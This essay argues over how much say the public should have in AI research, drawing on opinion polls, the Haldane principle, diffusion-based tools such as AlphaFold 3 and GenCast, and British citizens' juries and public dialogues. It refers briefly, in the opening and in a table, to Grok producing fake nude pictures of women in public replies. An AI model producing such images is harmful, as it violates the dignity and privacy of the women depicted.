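The case for public control starts from the harm that AI work can do to people who never chose it, such as the women in Grok's pictures. The public also supplies much of what the work needs, including pictures and text for training, taxes for university laboratories, and electricity. An unhappy customer can cancel her subscription, but a woman whose face appears in a fake nude has no similar way to object. On this view, nothing else restrains private laboratories, so the public should have a say in what they do.

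Courts can award damages against AI companies, regulators can fine them, and their employees and investors can object. But courts and regulators mostly act after someone has broken a law, and investors care mainly about profit. None of them has the job of judging whether a legal but unpopular project is worth doing. Public trust doesn't make up for this, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Britain, 60% of adults don't feel they have meaningful input into what the government does about AI, according to a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey cited in the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*.

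These reasons support giving the public a say, but not the power to decide. People who live beside a hospital should have a say in where its ambulances park, because the sirens wake them up, but it doesn't follow that they should choose its surgical techniques. Similarly, if AI makes someone's life worse, they have a strong claim to be heard about that, but a weaker claim to choose between two research proposals.

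Under the Haldane principle in British law, ministers may set broad priorities for publicly funded research, but researchers judge the individual proposals. Voters therefore have some influence, through the government they elect, over how much money goes to medicine or AI, but almost none over which method a biologist tries. The principle doesn't cover private laboratories, which do much of the most expensive AI research with their own money.

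### Ignorance, wording and trade-offs

A common objection is that the public knows too little to judge, but the evidence that knowledge raises approval of AI research is mixed. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a British survey of 1,465 people in which 77% supported public funding for scientific research in general, but only 42% did when the research involved generative AI. The drop was especially large among people who understand science best, as well as among women, younger people and those on the political left. This also seems to weaken the objection, because if ignorance explained the drop, it should have been smallest among those who understand science best.

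One possible explanation is that people who know how science works have more reason to worry about invented references and careless analysis. They may also have supported ordinary research more strongly to begin with, so their support could drop further. People can also understand science without understanding AI. Most respondents probably pictured a scientist asking a chatbot to write her paper, although "generative AI" also covers programs that predict the shapes of molecules. A funder that took the 42% literally might cut work that the same people would have liked.

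Opinion can also change with the wording of a question, as it can with the framing of news. In AIPI's poll, 57% of voters supported banning local data centres, but only 38% did when the question offered safety standards as an alternative. These answers can be consistent, because someone who wants some kind of control may choose a ban when the only alternative is nothing, then drop it when offered an option she prefers. The result does show that whoever writes the options has a great deal of power over the answer. Opinion on the pace of AI is steadier, since two pollsters found nearly the same share saying "too quickly" seven months apart.

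Polls also seldom make people face a trade-off. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, and 69% agreed that it was important for the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. At least 46% must therefore have held both views. They could have both if China slowed down too, but the poll doesn't show what they would choose if it didn't. The question about safety standards was better in this respect because it mentioned slower development as a downside.

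### One method for pictures, proteins and weather

Some people object that nobody, expert or not, can foresee what basic research will lead to. Diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, is a good example. Researchers proposed it in a 2015 paper, borrowing the idea from physics and testing it on handwritten digits and pictures of tree bark. Nobody reading that paper at the time could have had a settled view on whether the technique would benefit society.

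AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2024, uses diffusion to predict how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. It starts from random atom positions, much as an image generator starts from random pixels. Its network, trained to remove noise from known structures, then moves the atoms step by step into a plausible arrangement. Information about the molecules guides this process in place of a user's written request.

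GenCast, a weather model from the same company, starts from random noise spread over a map of the globe. It removes the noise, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, to produce a plausible state 12 hours later. Repeating this 30 times produces a 15-day forecast. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so if 40 of 50 forecasts have a storm reaching the coast, forecasters can put the risk at about 80%. In tests on the weather of 2019, GenCast beat the leading European forecasting system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

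Both teams adapted a 2022 method that Karras and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia had developed and tested on small pictures, including human and animal faces. The method sets how much noise to use in training and how to scale the network's inputs and outputs. A funder that refused all research on generating pictures because the public disliked the results could have unknowingly delayed better forecasts.

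Suppose someone is convinced that image generators do more harm than good. To decide whether to oppose the research behind them, she has to consider its other uses too. Let $v_k$ be the net benefit of use $k$, and $p_k$ the probability that the research makes that use possible when it would otherwise not have happened. The expected value of the research is

$$V=\sum_k p_k v_k$$

Say she puts image generators at −10 with a probability of 0.9, better weather forecasts at +40 with a probability of 0.1, and new medicines at +100 with a probability of 0.1. Then

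$$V=-9+4+10=5$$

She should support the research even though she expects it to produce something she dislikes and thinks each good use is unlikely. But if she lowers the probability of new medicines to 0.04, the total is −1 and she should oppose the research. The numbers are invented, and in 2015 nobody could have estimated the real ones that closely. This uncertainty counts against a confident public veto, but also against researchers who promise cures.

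People who say they oppose image generators may be objecting to different things, and most of their objections don't reach the science:

| What someone opposes | Example of a complaint | What would answer it | Does it apply to GenCast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method | Anyone who reads the research can build a machine for making fakes | Not doing or not publishing the research | Partly, because it uses the same method |
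| A product | A company trained its generator on artists' pictures without asking | Licensing the pictures or withdrawing the product | No, it learned from weather records |
| A way of deploying the product | Grok undressed women in public replies | Refusing such requests | No |

Most complaints about image generators concern the product or how it is deployed. AlphaFold 3 learned mainly from a public archive where scientists deposit protein structures for others to use, so an illustrator's complaint about Stable Diffusion's training images doesn't apply to it.

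Google DeepMind first published AlphaFold 3 without the code, and scientists complained that they couldn't check or build on the work. The company released the code for academic use six months later. The critics objected to how the method was deployed, not to the method itself, and wanted more people to be able to use it.

The objection to the method is harder to dismiss, because publishing a better way to make pictures does help people who want to make fakes. It applies less to a mathematical result about removing noise, which could be useful in many fields, than to a technique for making fake skin look more realistic, which probably won't improve a weather forecast. Defenders of image generators can therefore claim only some of the credit for AlphaFold 3. Scientific uses may also stop depending on diffusion. Google DeepMind's next weather model, WeatherNext 2, replaced repeated noise removal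 with a faster method in 2025.

Disliking image generators is a good reason to support rules for them, and perhaps to oppose public funding for research whose only likely use is better fakes. But it is a weak reason to oppose diffusion research as a whole.

### Citizens' juries and public dialogues

Pollsters usually want an immediate answer, and few people have a considered opinion on denoising. In a citizens' jury, organisers recruit perhaps 12 to 25 people to reflect a wider population, pay them, and have them hear and question experts for several days before they reach conclusions. A citizens' assembly does the same with more people. A public dialogue is usually less structured and may not end in a vote.

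In 2019, researchers ran two juries on AI in Coventry and Manchester, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they mostly preferred accuracy. For recruiting staff and dealing with offenders, they thought explanations were at least as important. Making AI explain itself is a research field, and these answers can help set research priorities by suggesting where that work is most needed. A poll question about whether AI should explain its decisions would probably have found a large majority in favor and would not have shown this difference.

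A more recent British example is about research itself. DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* describes three workshops in autumn 2025 on AI trained on sensitive data such as health records. The 22 participants came from Balsall Heath, an area of Birmingham, and the organisers particularly wanted people who knew little about the subject. Presentations, small-group discussions and activities gave participants enough background to offer informed views.

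The participants were optimistic about the benefits to the public. *Let's talk AI*, which appears to cover the same project, reports that they thought AI could make research faster and more accurate. Existing safeguards at the secure facilities that hold such data reassured them about their own privacy, but they still feared misuse of the data and the AI. They wanted the training data to represent different groups of people, and AI to remain a tool and not make the decisions. An organisation can act on these conditions for doing the research more easily than on a percentage for or against it.

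Twenty-two people can't show how common a view is. Even if the organisers had drawn them at random from the whole country, the margin of error on a result near 50% would be about 21 points. Small groups can also miss minority views altogether. If 5% of the population holds a view, the probability that none of 22 randomly chosen people holds it is

$$0.95^{22}\approx 0.32$$

Polls are much better at counting opinions, while juries are better at finding out what people think once they have had time to consider the reasons. Organisers could combine the two by having a jury work out the realistic options and then polling a large probability sample on them.

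Deliberation can change both the participants and the project. The British charity Nesta had members of the public discuss an AI tool that analyses responses to government consultations. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI social readiness* reports that the government team developing the tool accepted every recommendation, including testing alternatives to the OpenAI model it used and measuring the environmental impact. Participants' belief that public sector AI would benefit society rose by 16%, and their comfort with its use in public services rose by 12%. Learning about the tool may have reassured them, but they may also have warmed to it simply because they had spent hours trying to improve it.

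Accepting a recommendation doesn't guarantee carrying it out. The recommendations also mostly concerned how to build the tool well, and a jury that told the developers to stop would be a harder test.

The organisers of a public dialogue also choose its question. The UK government's science department funds Sciencewise, the country's main programme for public dialogue on science, through the national research funding agency (Weeks, 2026, *Sciencewise*). The results therefore reach people who can act on them, but those people also have an interest in the research going ahead. Cambridge University's AI programme held dialogues in Cambridge and Liverpool in September 2024 to connect social needs to AI research. The foreword to ai@cam's *AI and the Missions for Government* describes the problem as a gap between AI's potential and our ability to use it for public benefit. A participant who thought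 the money should go to nurses instead would have had to challenge the premise of the event.

The report described by the University of Edinburgh recommends a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, which could build experience and perhaps choose some of its own questions. Its members could reasonably decide what public research money should be for, whose data researchers may use, and which harms would justify stopping a project, while leaving the choice of methods to researchers. Public funders could write these decisions into their grants, but private laboratories could ignore them unless Parliament made them law.
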